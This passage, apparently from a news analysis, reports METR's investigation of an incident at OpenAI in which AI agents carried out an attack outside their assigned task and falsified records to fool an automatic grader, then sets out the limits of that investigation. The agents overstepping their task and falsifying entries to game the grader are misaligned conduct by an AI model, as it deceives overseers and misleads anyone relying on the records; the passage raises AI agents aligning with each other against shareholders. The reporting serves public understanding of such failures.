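If the agents shared a goal, it was not OpenAI's. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR describes one agent that refused to take part and another that held back from the most damaging steps. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records METR examined, although all the falsified entries it found were small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automatic grader rather than people, but the records would also have misled anyone who relied on them. This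 makes Patel's worry that AI managers might agree with each other but not with the shareholders seem reasonable.

METR's findings about motives are tentative. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to answer, but OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove confidential details from the report. They could not run the main model themselves, and their mandate did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Because there was far too much material for three people to read, they relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable, to analyse it and classify the motives. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been testing when the incident began, did much of this work.
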